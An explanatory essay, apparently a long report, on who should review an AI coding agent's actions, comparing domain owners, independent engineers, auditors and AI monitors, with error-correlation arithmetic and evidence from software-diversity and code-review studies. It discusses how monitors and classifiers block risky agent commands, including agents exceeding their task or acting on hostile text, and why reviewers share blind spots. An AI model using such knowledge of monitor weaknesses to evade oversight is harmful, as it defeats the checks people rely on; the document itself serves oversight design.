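# Familiarity and independence in choosing who oversees an AI agent

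## Who can oversee an AI agent, and what the choice involves

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, changing code or making payments. Those actions can be wrong, so an organisation that uses agents has to decide who checks them. It can choose people who know the affected system well, people who had no part in the work, or another AI model.

In a hypothetical case, a payments company handles card payments and refunds for online shops. Some refunds fail because the customer's bank doesn't answer or the customer has closed the card, and staff clear these failures by hand. The engineer who owns the refund code is tired of this and tells the company's coding agent that a refund with no answer within thirty seconds has failed and should be sent again. The engineer also asks the agent to find some way to deal with closed cards. The agent reads the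 code, writes about forty new lines and a few tests, runs the tests, which all pass, and submits the result. The new code sends a refund a second time if the bank hasn't answered within thirty seconds. If the bank declines a refund because the card no longer exists, the code looks for another card on the customer's account and sends the money there.

Five candidates could check this change:

- the engineer who owns the refund code and asked for the change
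- an engineer from another team
- an outside auditor
- the same AI model in a new session, with no memory of the first
- a model from another developer

Only the details of the refund example are made up. According to Stripe's *Minions*, the payments company merges over 1,300 changes a week that its own unattended agents wrote from start to finish and people then reviewed. Stripe describes a typical run as starting with a message in the office chat program Slack, much like the refund engineer's request.

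The coding agent differs from older software in that nobody set its steps in advance. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. It plans, acts, checks the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's answer. There is no agreed definition, but most include independent planning and action over several steps, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

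The *domain owner* is the person or team responsible for the system or area the agent's action affects, here the refund engineer. An *independent reviewer* is someone who did not do or request the work, does not answer to those who did, and has nothing to gain from its approval. A *monitor* is an AI model or classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as safe and risky) that checks an agent's actions or output.

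### Three points at which to check

By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks its user for permission before it writes a file or runs a command, according to the product's documentation. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy works similarly and explains complicated commands in plain English to the person approving them, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026), a law firm's summary of revised guidance from Singapore's IMDA. IMDA advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes actions and irreversible ones, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages to people or making payments. It also suggests a stop when the agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its area of work.

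The person overseeing an agent does not have to approve each step. In the "plan mode" that Anthropic describes, the user reads, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent acts. A monitor can also approve most steps in the person's place. Anthropic offers a mode in which a separate classifier checks each command and blocks those that look risky, for instance because the agent is going beyond its task or acting on hostile text it has come across.

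A check at this point can prevent harm, but the reviewer often sees very little. The refund agent opened some files, edited one and ran the tests, and a person approving those commands one at a time would have had no reason to refuse any of them.

Programmers submit finished work as a *pull request*, a bundle of proposed changes that others read, comment on and approve before it joins the main copy of the code. At this stage the reviewer can see the whole change, and none of it has reached a customer. The choice of reviewer also tends to become a written rule here. On GitHub, where many companies keep their code, a user can ask the Copilot agent for a change and then review it. If the project requires approvals, that user's approval does not count and somebody else must approve the change, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Under that rule, the refund engineer could read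 the change and comment on it but could not give the required approval.

In September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that an approval from Copilot can count toward the number a change requires. The feature is off unless an administrator turns it on, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Without it, Copilot still gives an opinion on whether the change is ready, but that opinion doesn't count as an approval. Anthropic's teaching material on AI code review recommends that the model's findings neither approve nor block a change, and that every part of the code have a human owner whose approval is required. A company therefore has to decide whether to ask each candidate for an opinion and whether to let that opinion count as an approval.

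In the loosest of the four arrangements that IMDA lists, the agent works without needing approval, and someone may audit its actions later. Rajah & Tann report that Dayos, an automation company, applies three levels of oversight to one agent that handles internal IT requests. The agent resets passwords on its own, subject to biweekly audits. For moderately serious problems, it proposes a fix and waits for a person. It is not allowed to change anyone's access permissions.

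An auditor can compare last month's refunds with the bank statements, which someone reviewing the refund code beforehand could not do, but by then the money has been sent. Auditors also check whether earlier reviews were done properly. Companies that handle card data have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), under which the assessor examines evidence of past code changes and interviews staff to confirm that proper reviews took place.

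### What "familiar" and "independent" cover

When someone recommends a reviewer who is "familiar with the work", they may mean any of three things.

*Knowledge of the domain* is what the reviewer knows about the system, its users and the rules that apply to it. It differs from general skill at reviewing, and the PCI Security Standards Council's payment card standard treats the two separately. The standard requires human code reviewers to know code-review technique and secure programming, and its guidance adds that it helps to assign them applications they are familiar with. Some of this knowledge can be written down. Anthropic gives the example of an insurer's web page that requests a claim's status from an older internal system every time the page redraws. The code looks fine, but the written plan calls for the page to store the answer because the older system can handle only fifty requests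 a second. A reviewer looking only at the changed lines would not see the plan.

*Acquaintance with the author* is knowing whoever did the work. Here the author is partly an agent and partly the engineer who instructed it. A person who has used the agent for a year knows what it tends to get wrong, but may also have stopped checking its work carefully. Acquaintance can gradually become a *tie*, which is a relationship of pay, loyalty, hierarchy or repeated contact between the reviewer and the party under review.

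*Involvement in the work* means having contributed to it, for example by writing the request, approving the plan, or fixing a line or two. The refund engineer wrote none of the forty lines but is still heavily involved, because the idea behind half of them came from the engineer's request.

In the strict sense, familiarity means only knowledge of the domain. Using the word only in this sense avoids a common confusion, in which an argument that reviewers should know the system turns into an argument that they should be friends with its builders.

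Independence also has different kinds. Engineering standards divide it differently, into technical, managerial and financial independence. A reviewer has *independence of interest* if they gain nothing by approving the work and lose nothing by rejecting it. They have *independence of reporting line* if they do not answer to the people who did or requested the work. The two usually go together, but an engineer with a different manager may still need the refund change before they can start a project of their own.

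*Independence of information* means forming a view from the work itself rather than from its author's account of it. A new session of the same model can have this. Anthropic recommends a review step in which a fresh copy of the model gets the changed lines and the criteria for judging them, but not the reasoning that led to the change. Lecture slides from UT Austin contrast this with asking the original session whether it missed anything. The original session still has its earlier choices in its input, which makes it easy for the model to agree with them. The slides add that the new session is "not automatically smarter", but is useful because it starts from the change rather than the builder's account of it.

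*Independence of method or training* means that the overseer acquired its habits of error in a different way from the agent. A new session of the same model has almost none. When GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, a reviewing agent that runs on a different developer's model from the coding agent, it said that a model reviewing its own work brings "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". At first, a GPT model from OpenAI reviewed the work of Anthropic's Claude models. Since May 2026, Claude has also reviewed GPT's work, according to GitHub (2026). People can lack this independence too, since two engineers who learned the refund system from the same colleague may have learned the same mistake.

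The definition of an independent reviewer covers interest, reporting line and involvement, but not information or training, so a reviewer can fully meet it and still miss what the agent missed. A new session of the model that wrote the code fits the definition awkwardly, because it is a separate run of the same model.

### Where the five candidates stand

The placings below are for the invented case. A real company would have to work out its own.

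| | Owner who asked for the change | Engineer from another team | Outside auditor | Same model, new session | Another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the domain | High | Some | Knows the rules, hardly the code | General knowledge, plus what it gets to read | General knowledge, plus what it gets to read |
| Acquaintance with the author | High | Some | None | None carried over | None |
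| Involvement in the work | High | None | None | None in this session | None |
| Independence of interest | Low | Fairly high | High, apart from the fee | No pay or career at stake | No pay or career at stake |
| Independence of reporting line | Low | Fairly high | High | Depends on who controls it | Depends on who controls it |
| Independence of information | Low | High, unless the owner explains the change first | High | High, if it gets only the change and the criteria | High, on the same condition |
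| Independence of method or training | Low wherever the agent followed the request | Some | High | Very low | Higher, though how much higher needs measuring |

Somebody writes a model's instructions, decides which files it reviews and can switch it off, so it makes sense to ask about its reporting line even though it has no manager. In the set-up Anthropic recommends, the technical lead writes the review policy, including what the model should skip. If the refund engineer is the technical lead, they control the reviewer of their own request, whichever company trained the model.

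Familiarity and independence can vary separately, although the table's five candidates, from owner to auditor, suggest that a company must give up knowledge to gain independence. An engineer who maintained the refund code for three years and moved to a different department last spring would know the domain almost as well as the owner, despite having had no part in the change and answering to someone else. A graduate who joined the owner's team on Monday would be weak on both counts, knowing almost nothing about refunds and reporting to the owner. In its card standard, the PCI Security Standards Council assumes that companies can find someone like the engineer, or near enough. It requires a reviewer other than the code's author, favours one who is familiar with the application, and has a manager who is neither author nor reviewer approve the release.

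### The short case for each side

The argument for the owner starts from the closed cards, where the new code pays the refund to the customer's other card without asking the customer to agree. When a customer withdraws from a purchase, Article 13 of the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, *Obligations of the trader in the event of withdrawal*, requires the shop to return the money by the same means of payment the customer used, unless the customer has expressly agreed to another and pays no fee for it. On a plain reading, another card is another means of payment. A reviewer who knew a little about card payments might miss this and recall only that Visa's *Requirements and Best Practices for Purchase Return Authorization Messages for Acquirers* (2020) let a shop refund to a different Visa account if the original was no longer valid or the bank had declined the refund.

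An outsider may well not know this rule. The auditor might, and either AI model may have the text of the directive in its training data. But the reviewer also has to know that this piece of code serves shops in the EU and that no page in the checkout collects the customer's agreement. The owner knows both without looking anything up.

The argument against the owner starts with the thirty-second limit in the request, which counts a refund as failed if the bank hasn't answered by then. Sometimes the bank has paid the customer but its reply has been lost. The new code then pays again, unless both attempts carry the same reference number, which lets the bank recognise the duplicate. The owner compares the code with the request, finds that it matches, and approves it. The tests don't catch the error because the agent wrote them from the same request, and in all of them a bank that doesn't reply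 hasn't paid.

The engineer from the other team never made that assumption and has a decent chance of asking what it means when a bank doesn't reply. A new session of the same model doesn't have the request either, but if its training inclines it to treat a missing reply as a failure, it may accept the code for the same reason the earlier session wrote it. If the owner and the other engineer both read the change, the company could catch both faults. The benefit of the second reader depends on the two reviewers' error correlation, which measures how much more often they miss the same faults than they would by chance.

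## Working out how much a second reviewer adds

Suppose the payments company already runs a monitor on every change its coding agent submits and now wants a person to read the changes too. Either of them can stop a change, so a fault reaches customers only if both let it through. The company therefore needs to know how often the person will catch faults that the monitor misses, which can differ a lot from how often the person catches faults overall.

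### From miss rates to false agreement

A reviewer's *miss rate* is the share of faulty actions that the reviewer accepts. It ignores good work that the reviewer wrongly rejects, so someone who rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero. *False agreement* occurs when two reviewers accept the same faulty item. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) define it in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* for two AI models that accept the same false claim, but the arithmetic applies equally to people.

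Let p₁ and p₂ be the two reviewers' miss rates, and let FA be the share of faulty items that both accept. If their misses were independent, FA would be p₁ times p₂. For example, if a monitor misses 30% of faults and a person misses 20%, then 6% of faults would get past both.

Reviewers often miss the same things, though. Their error correlation, written ρ, is zero if the overlap is what chance would produce, positive if the overlap is larger and negative if it is smaller. The formula for FA follows from the definition of a correlation:

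1. For each fault, let E₁ be 1 if the first reviewer misses it and 0 if not, and let E₂ do the same for the second reviewer. The average of E₁ over all faults is p₁, and the average of E₂ is p₂.
2. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both reviewers miss the fault, so its average is FA.
3. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p₁p₂. This is the overlap beyond chance.
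4. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average of E₁² is also p₁. The variance of E₁ is therefore p₁ − p₁², or p₁(1 − p₁), and its standard deviation is the square root of that. The same goes for E₂.
5. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Multiplying both sides by the standard deviations and adding p₁p₂ gives the formula.

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

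The derivation does not depend on why the reviewers miss faults, so the formula is exact for any two reviewers and any collection of faults. However, a value of ρ measured on one collection may be wrong for another.

The miss rates alone put limits on FA. Two reviewers can't both miss more faults than the better of them misses alone. And if their miss rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable. In symbols:

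max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

With miss rates of 30% and 20%, FA can be anything from zero to 20%. With 60% and 70%, it is at least 30%. These limits also restrict ρ, often keeping it well below 1. For miss rates of 30% and 20%, the maximum ρ is about 0.76, reached when the monitor misses everything the person misses. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore closer to the worst case than it would be if ρ could reach 1.

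### Choosing between the owner and an outsider

In this invented example, the monitor misses 30% of faults and the company can afford one human reviewer. The owner of the refund code misses 20% but tends to miss the same faults as the monitor. An outsider misses 40%, but few of those are faults the monitor also misses.

| | Owner | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| Error correlation with the monitor | 0.5 | 0.1 |
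| Both would miss by chance alone | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Extra misses from the correlation | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| Both miss | 15.2% | 14.2% |

The outsider adds slightly more than the owner. Of 100 faulty changes, the monitor lets 30 through. The owner catches about 15 of those 30 and the outsider about 16. The owner misses only a fifth of all faults but about half of those that get past the monitor, because the monitor has already stopped most of the faults the owner is good at catching.

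The outsider's small lead disappears if the outsider misses more than about 43% of faults, or if the correlation between the owner's misses and the monitor's is below 0.45. A company would struggle to measure either figure that precisely. Gorbett and colleagues warn that a more diverse overseer may make more errors, which can cancel the benefit of diversity. Even an outsider whose misses had no correlation with the monitor's would need to catch about half of all faults to match the owner here.

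If the company had no monitor and could use only one of the two people, the owner would be better, missing 20 faults in 100 while the other person would miss 40. So which person is better depends on what other checks are in place, and a company that drops the monitor to save money should also reconsider its choice of human reviewer.

### Programs that failed together

Two reviewers who have never spoken to each other can still have a ρ above zero. Software engineers assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write their own version of the same program, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If the versions do fail independently, adding more of them makes the system much more reliable.

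Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a 28th program they trusted.

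The students had written good programs. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But more than one program failed in 1,255 of the million tests, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 tests would have had more than one failure.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, accounted for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so local teaching doesn't explain the overlap.

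Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the experiment measured a casual classroom process rather than N-version programming done properly, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that the programs had been tested too little. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

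Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no statistical test of whether its programs failed together. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A team that included one of the critics had also rejected independence in a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities.

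Knight and Leveson were right about independence, and the critics had no data that contradicted them. The complaint about scale was fair, since students wrote the programs, which were a few hundred lines long, but it applied nearly as well to the UCLA experiment.

Extra versions can be useful even if they don't fail independently. According to the reply, the single programs failed about 700 times per million tests on average, while a majority vote among three of them failed about 40 times. Voting therefore removed more than nine in ten failures, though independent failures at the same rates would have left only about one per million tests. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

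*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It tested 48 programs made with models from several developers. More than one program failed in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where they needed the smallest circle containing them. Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures by individual programs.

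### Why strangers miss the same faults

Before the 1986 paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* how programs can fail together even if their programmers work in complete isolation. Their model assumes only that some inputs are harder than others.

In terms of reviewers, let θ be the difficulty of a fault, meaning the share of all the reviewers a company might pick who would miss it. Pick two reviewers at random. On a fault of difficulty θ, they both miss with probability θ². To get FA, average θ² over all the faults. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so with p as the average miss rate:

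FA = p² + Var(θ)

For example, suppose that half of all faults are easy and 10% of reviewers miss them, while the other half are hard and 50% of reviewers miss them. The average miss rate is 30%, so if misses were independent, FA would be 9%. But two reviewers both miss 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall, which gives a ρ of about 0.19. This correlation arises even if the reviewers have never met and share no particular bias. If one of them misses a fault, it was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to miss it too.

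The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard, which hardly ever happens, so reviewers drawn from the same pool should be positively correlated by default. The effect can be large. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, using five programs instead of one cuts failures about a hundredfold, but the reduction would be more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs failed independently. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how several programs fail together, because the chance of a joint failure varies from input to input. The two-reviewer formula is therefore not enough for a panel of three or more.

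Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs made by different methods. Each method has its own difficulties, and what is hard for method A may be easy for method B:

FA = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the faults that are hard for A to find are mostly easy for B, the pair does better than two independent reviewers would. Engineers use the term *forced diversity* for requiring teams to use different programming languages or testing methods instead of just keeping the teams apart. For a company, this supports choosing reviewers whose methods or training are independent. Adding a second engineer who reads the same lines in the same way as the first is closer to using method A twice.

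Forced diversity has a clear advantage when methods A and B are equally good. If using A twice would leave as many faults as using B twice, then using each once leaves fewer. This is not guaranteed when one method is better than the other. Littlewood and colleagues explain in their 2001 review that B may be so much less reliable than A that using A twice works better, however different B's failures are from A's.

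The best illustration for reviewers comes from railway signalling. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) used an experiment in which 27 computer science students looked for faults by reading code and 36 others by running tests. Both groups worked on the same two programs, each containing eight *seeded faults*, known faults planted to measure how many a reviewer catches.

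On the second program, readers missed 44% of the faults on average and testers missed 49%. From the share of students who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two readers would both miss 25.3% of the faults and two testers 32.9%. A reader and a tester would both miss only 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if their misses were independent. On the first program, the mixed pair's advantage was smaller, at 19.9% against 23.5% for two readers, and the correlation between readers' and testers' misses was slightly positive. Testers missed more faults than readers on both programs, but adding a tester to a reader still helped more than adding a second reader. These pairs are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that one reviewer's success on a given fault doesn't affect the other's. A tester who had already heard the reader's opinion might do worse.

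### The agent's faults are a selected sample

A miss rate is an average over a set of faults, and the faults in a standard test differ from the ones the agent leaves in its work. The agent makes some kinds of mistake more often than others. It also runs tests and fixes the problems it notices, so the faults that remain are disproportionately ones it could not recognise. If the agent tends to make a kind of mistake that the reviewer tends to miss, which is called a *shared blind spot*, the reviewer will miss a larger share of the faults in the agent's work than in the test.

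Suppose the owner's 20% and the outsider's 40% miss rates came from a test with 100 seeded faults. Eighty of the faults break a refund rule. The owner knows the rules and misses 8 of these, while the outsider misses 36. The other 20 rest on an assumption the owner shares, such as that a refund has failed if the bank doesn't reply. The owner misses 12 of those and the outsider misses 4.

The agent writes what the owner asks for, so its work has a different mix of faults. Out of 100, say 40 break a rule and 60 rest on one of the owner's assumptions. If both people miss the same share of each kind as before, the owner now misses 4 plus 36, a total of 40, and the outsider misses 18 plus 12, a total of 30. The outsider is now the better choice even as the only reviewer, although neither person's reviewing ability has changed. A new session of the agent's own model could become the worse choice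 in the same way, if many of the agent's faults come from the training they share.

In the railway experiment, readers missed 70% of the faults in code that dealt with train "subroutes" and 33% of the other faults, while testers missed 29% of the subroute faults and 55% of the others. Readers had the lower miss rate overall because only a quarter of the seeded faults involved subroutes. If three quarters had, readers would have missed 61% of all faults and testers 36%.

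There is some evidence that checking leaves shared faults behind. In the 1986 experiment, about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips but miss common misconceptions. In the UCLA experiment, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included one identical pair, and the 11 found afterwards included another, though two pairs are very little evidence. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of AI models judge fixed claims, and they note that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

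A company can estimate the miss rate more accurately by testing reviewers on faults from the agent's past work. But if it collects only the faults that earlier reviewers caught, it leaves out the ones everybody missed, and the test will make reviewers with the same blind spots look better than they are.

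## How much a reviewer needs to know about the work: evidence from code review

The miss rates of 20% for the owner and 40% for the outsider are hypothetical. Most of the real evidence on how much a reviewer's knowledge helps comes from code review, because software projects record each change, who reviewed it and what the reviewer wrote. Nearly all of this evidence is about people reviewing other people's code, so it may not fully apply to code written by an agent.

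Some studies count the comments reviewers make, and others count the defects they find. A few count *escaped defects*, which get past review and turn up later. Calculating a miss rate requires counts of both found and escaped defects, which very few studies have.

### From inspection meetings to online review

*A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies published from 2013 to 2025, describes how a pull request usually gets reviewed. One or more colleagues comment, the developer replies or revises the code, and this repeats until the reviewers approve. Everyone works through a tool such as GitHub or Gerrit, often at different times of day.

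Before such tools were common, companies held *inspections*, long meetings in which a group went through the code line by line. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues had professional developers inspect a commercial product they were building. The researchers varied the team size, the number of sessions and their order. None of these changes significantly affected the share of defects found, although some combinations made inspections take much longer.

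In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) investigated why the results still varied a lot between inspections. The size of the code, what it did and who inspected it together explained about half of the variation in effectiveness, while the inspection procedure explained 2%.

The result supports spending more effort on choosing the reviewer than on designing the meeting. It doesn't establish that expertise matters far more than procedure, because the half includes two properties of the code, and the analysis distinguished reviewers by who they were rather than by what they knew. The best reviewers may have been more careful instead of more knowledgeable.

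### Understanding the change

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers as they reviewed code. They also sorted 570 review comments by topic and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing code, given by 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments were about defects. Most of those were about simple logic errors, such as a forgotten special case.

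In the second most common type of comment, reviewers asked what a change did or why it was needed, and authors explained. Many interviewees said that understanding the change was the hardest part of reviewing. The programmers also rated finding defects as the goal that required the most understanding, well ahead of tidying up code. That may be why reviewers who don't know the code tend to comment on its formatting.

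In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed. One programmer wrote of familiar code, "I have more to say. I know what to say faster." These are comments and opinions, however, and Bacchelli and Bird did not check whether reviewers who knew the files caught more defects.

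Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) measured the difference in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*. They asked seven Microsoft developers to rate 145 comments on their own changes, rated another 844 themselves, and used the ratings to train a program to recognise useful comments. The program relied mainly on whether the code's author had later changed the code within a line of the comment. In testing, about 89% of the comments it labelled useful were useful. They then ran it on 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects, including Office and Bing.

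When people reviewed a file for the first time, between 32% and 37% of their comments were useful, depending on the project. For people who had reviewed the file before, the figure was 65% to 71%. The share of useful comments rose until about the fifth review and then levelled off at between 70% and 80%.

Having changed the file before made less difference, raising the share of useful comments from 60% to 71% at Bing but only from 62% to 63% at Exchange, Microsoft's email server. Reviewers who had changed the file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. Bosu and colleagues suspect that many teams have new developers review code before letting them change it, so most people already know a file when they first change it.

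In all five projects, reviewers from other teams made slightly more useful comments than reviewers from the author's own team, though the gap was under 1.5 percentage points in four of them. The researchers had expected the opposite. Knowing the file was associated with much better comments, but working with the author was not. The comparison between teams may be skewed, because authors may ask someone from another team mainly when that person is known to be good or has worked on the file.

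The measure favours insiders. A comment about indentation counted as useful if the author acted on it, but a question that led to no change did not, and newcomers probably ask more questions. Suppose the engineer from the other team asks what it means when a bank doesn't reply to a refund request. If the owner answers "it means the refund failed" and leaves the code alone, the best comment in the review counts as useless. The share of useful comments also doesn't account for problems the reviewer missed.

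### Security defects that reviewers missed

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared security defects that reviewers caught with ones they missed in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. It is a *case-control study*, a design from medicine in which researchers take two groups with different outcomes and look back for what might explain the difference.

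Paul and colleagues found the successes by searching 404,878 reviews for 105 security-related words and reading the promising matches by hand. They kept a review if the code looked vulnerable and its author had admitted the problem or fixed it, which left 516 reviews. They found the failures by tracing 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker back to the changes that had introduced them. Reviewers had approved 374 such changes.

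The two groups contained different kinds of defect. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous and 71 of the 75 failures to release a resource properly, both of which a reader can spot from a few lines. But they missed 72 of 81 failures to check input and 58 of 66 faults in access control, which a reviewer may only find by running the code or understanding much more of it. The refund to a different card is closer to the defects they missed, because nothing in the forty new lines looks wrong.

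These proportions are not miss rates. The researchers collected the two groups differently, so the ratio of one to the other means little, and neither group includes undiscovered defects.

Paul and colleagues then built a statistical model of which defects reviewers caught. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means reviewers were more likely to catch the defect as the factor increased.

| Factor | Odds ratio | Statistically significant? |
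|---|---|---|
| Share of the file's earlier reviews that this reviewer took part in | 1.83 | Yes |
| Each earlier review between this author and this reviewer | 1.01 | Yes |
| Each earlier review of any code by this reviewer | 0.99 | Yes |
| Share of the file's lines that the developer had written | 1.52 | No |
| Number of reviewers | 1.04 | No |
| Each additional directory that the change touches | 0.76 | Yes |
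| Change is a bug fix | 4.55 | Yes |

The first row agrees with the Microsoft result. By the paper's definition, 1.83 compares a reviewer who took part in all the file's earlier reviews with one who took part in none. Having written much of the file had no clear effect, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule one out. In both studies, having reviewed the file was a better sign than having written it. This is useful for a company that wants a reviewer who knows the code but didn't write it.

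Reviewers also tended to catch more defects when they and the code's author had more earlier reviews between them. The effect of a single review is tiny, but if each has the same effect, fifty would multiply the odds of catching a defect by about 1.6 (anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1, because the published figure is rounded). Paul and colleagues suggest that people who often review each other learn what mistakes the other tends to make, and they recommend encouraging such pairs.

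This is evidence, though fairly weak, against the idea that a reviewer should always be a stranger to the author. Two people who often review each other's code probably work on the same part of the system, and the model may not have separated the effect of knowing the author from the effect of knowing that part. Earlier reviews between the pair also accounted for only 1.2% of the model's explanatory power, compared with 7.1% for the reviewer's history with the file, although such figures depend partly on the order in which the researchers add the factors.

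Adding reviewers did not clearly help. Paul and colleagues also cite Meneely and Williams's earlier finding that files were more likely to be vulnerable when too many developers had worked on them. One person who knows a file well may be better than several who each know a little about it.

Questions asked during code review may be more useful than the Microsoft measure suggests. Munaiah and colleagues studied the Chromium project and found that reviews with less inquisitive discussion were more likely to have missed a vulnerability, according to a summary by Paul and colleagues.

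### When experts get the hard changes

In the Chromium OS study, reviewers who had done more reviews of any kind were, surprisingly, less likely to catch the defect. Most of them had also written a lot of code, so the model could not separate the effects of the two kinds of experience. Paul and colleagues suggest that people who review a lot may get tired, that they may have less time for each review, or that finding security defects may take a skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach.

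Another possibility is that projects send their most difficult changes to their most experienced reviewers. Suppose an expert misses 10% of easy faults and 40% of hard ones, while a newcomer misses 20% and 60%. If the changes the expert reviews contain 20 easy faults and 80 hard ones, the expert misses 2 easy faults and 32 hard ones, or 34 in all. If the newcomer's changes contain 80 easy faults and 20 hard ones, the newcomer misses 16 and 12, or 28 in all. Comparing only the totals would make the newcomer look like the better reviewer, even though the expert is better at finding both kinds of fault.

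The Chromium OS model controlled for the size and complexity of the change but not for the kind of defect, even though some kinds nearly always escaped. If experienced reviewers handled more of the access-control code, they would look worse than they were. People may also search sensitive code harder for vulnerabilities after release, which would raise the number of escaped defects counted against its reviewers.

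The problem affects the other studies too. At Microsoft, the files that someone reviews for the first time may differ from those they review every week. The inspection experiment's model included code size and function as well as the reviewers, which helps, but two pieces of code of the same size can still differ in difficulty.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, give a further reason to doubt precise estimates. They repeated an influential study by McIntosh and colleagues on the original data from Qt, a toolkit for building applications, then applied the same methods to Google's Chrome browser. They tested whether parts of the software that had received better reviews had fewer defects after release. Their measures of review included how much reviewers had worked on that part before, how many changes no expert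 had written or approved, and how much discussion the changes received.

The estimated link between the review measures and escaped defects changed with the choice of variables and from one release to the next. Models that left out code review fitted the data as well as those that included it, or better. The number of earlier defects and the size of the code predicted escaped defects much more reliably than the review measures did. A second kind of analysis also modelled how the measures influence one another. For instance, changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with a long history of defects. This analysis found no direct link between the review measures and escaped defects.

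McIntosh discussed the results with Krutauz and colleagues and agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones. Expert reviewers may still help. Krutauz and colleagues added up all the reviews in a directory, which could easily hide the effect of having the right person read one particular change. But nobody has reliably shown, from project records, how many escaped defects a more knowledgeable reviewer prevents.

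The evidence that knowing the code helps reviewers is still fairly good, since the survey answers, the comments and the file-level result from Chromium OS all agree. The size of the benefit is less clear. A company comparing two reviewers should not assume that the one who makes twice as many useful comments has half the miss rate.

### Knowing the code without knowing the author

Google's approval rules treat knowledge of the code and skill in the programming language separately. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues explain in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* that each part of Google's code has owners. If the author of a change isn't one of them, an owner must review it. Google also certifies engineers in each major language, a status it calls *readability*. If the author isn't certified in the language of the change, someone who is must approve it. Automated tools catch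 most style violations, so these reviewers mainly look at matters such as naming, testing and how the code is divided up.

The ownership rule ensures that the author or a reviewer knows the code, but when the author is an owner, the reviewer may know very little about it. If Google's rule applied to the refund change and the refund engineer counted as its author, an engineer who had never seen the refund code could meet the requirement for a second person by giving the only approval.

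Murphy-Hill and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer than any other study here to separating knowledge of the code from knowledge of the author. In early 2019, they gave volunteers at Google a browser extension that hid authors' names. The reviewers saw the same code and kept whatever they knew about it. The 300 engineers in this group reported on 5,217 reviews, and a randomly chosen control group of 95 reported on 1,935 reviews with the names visible.

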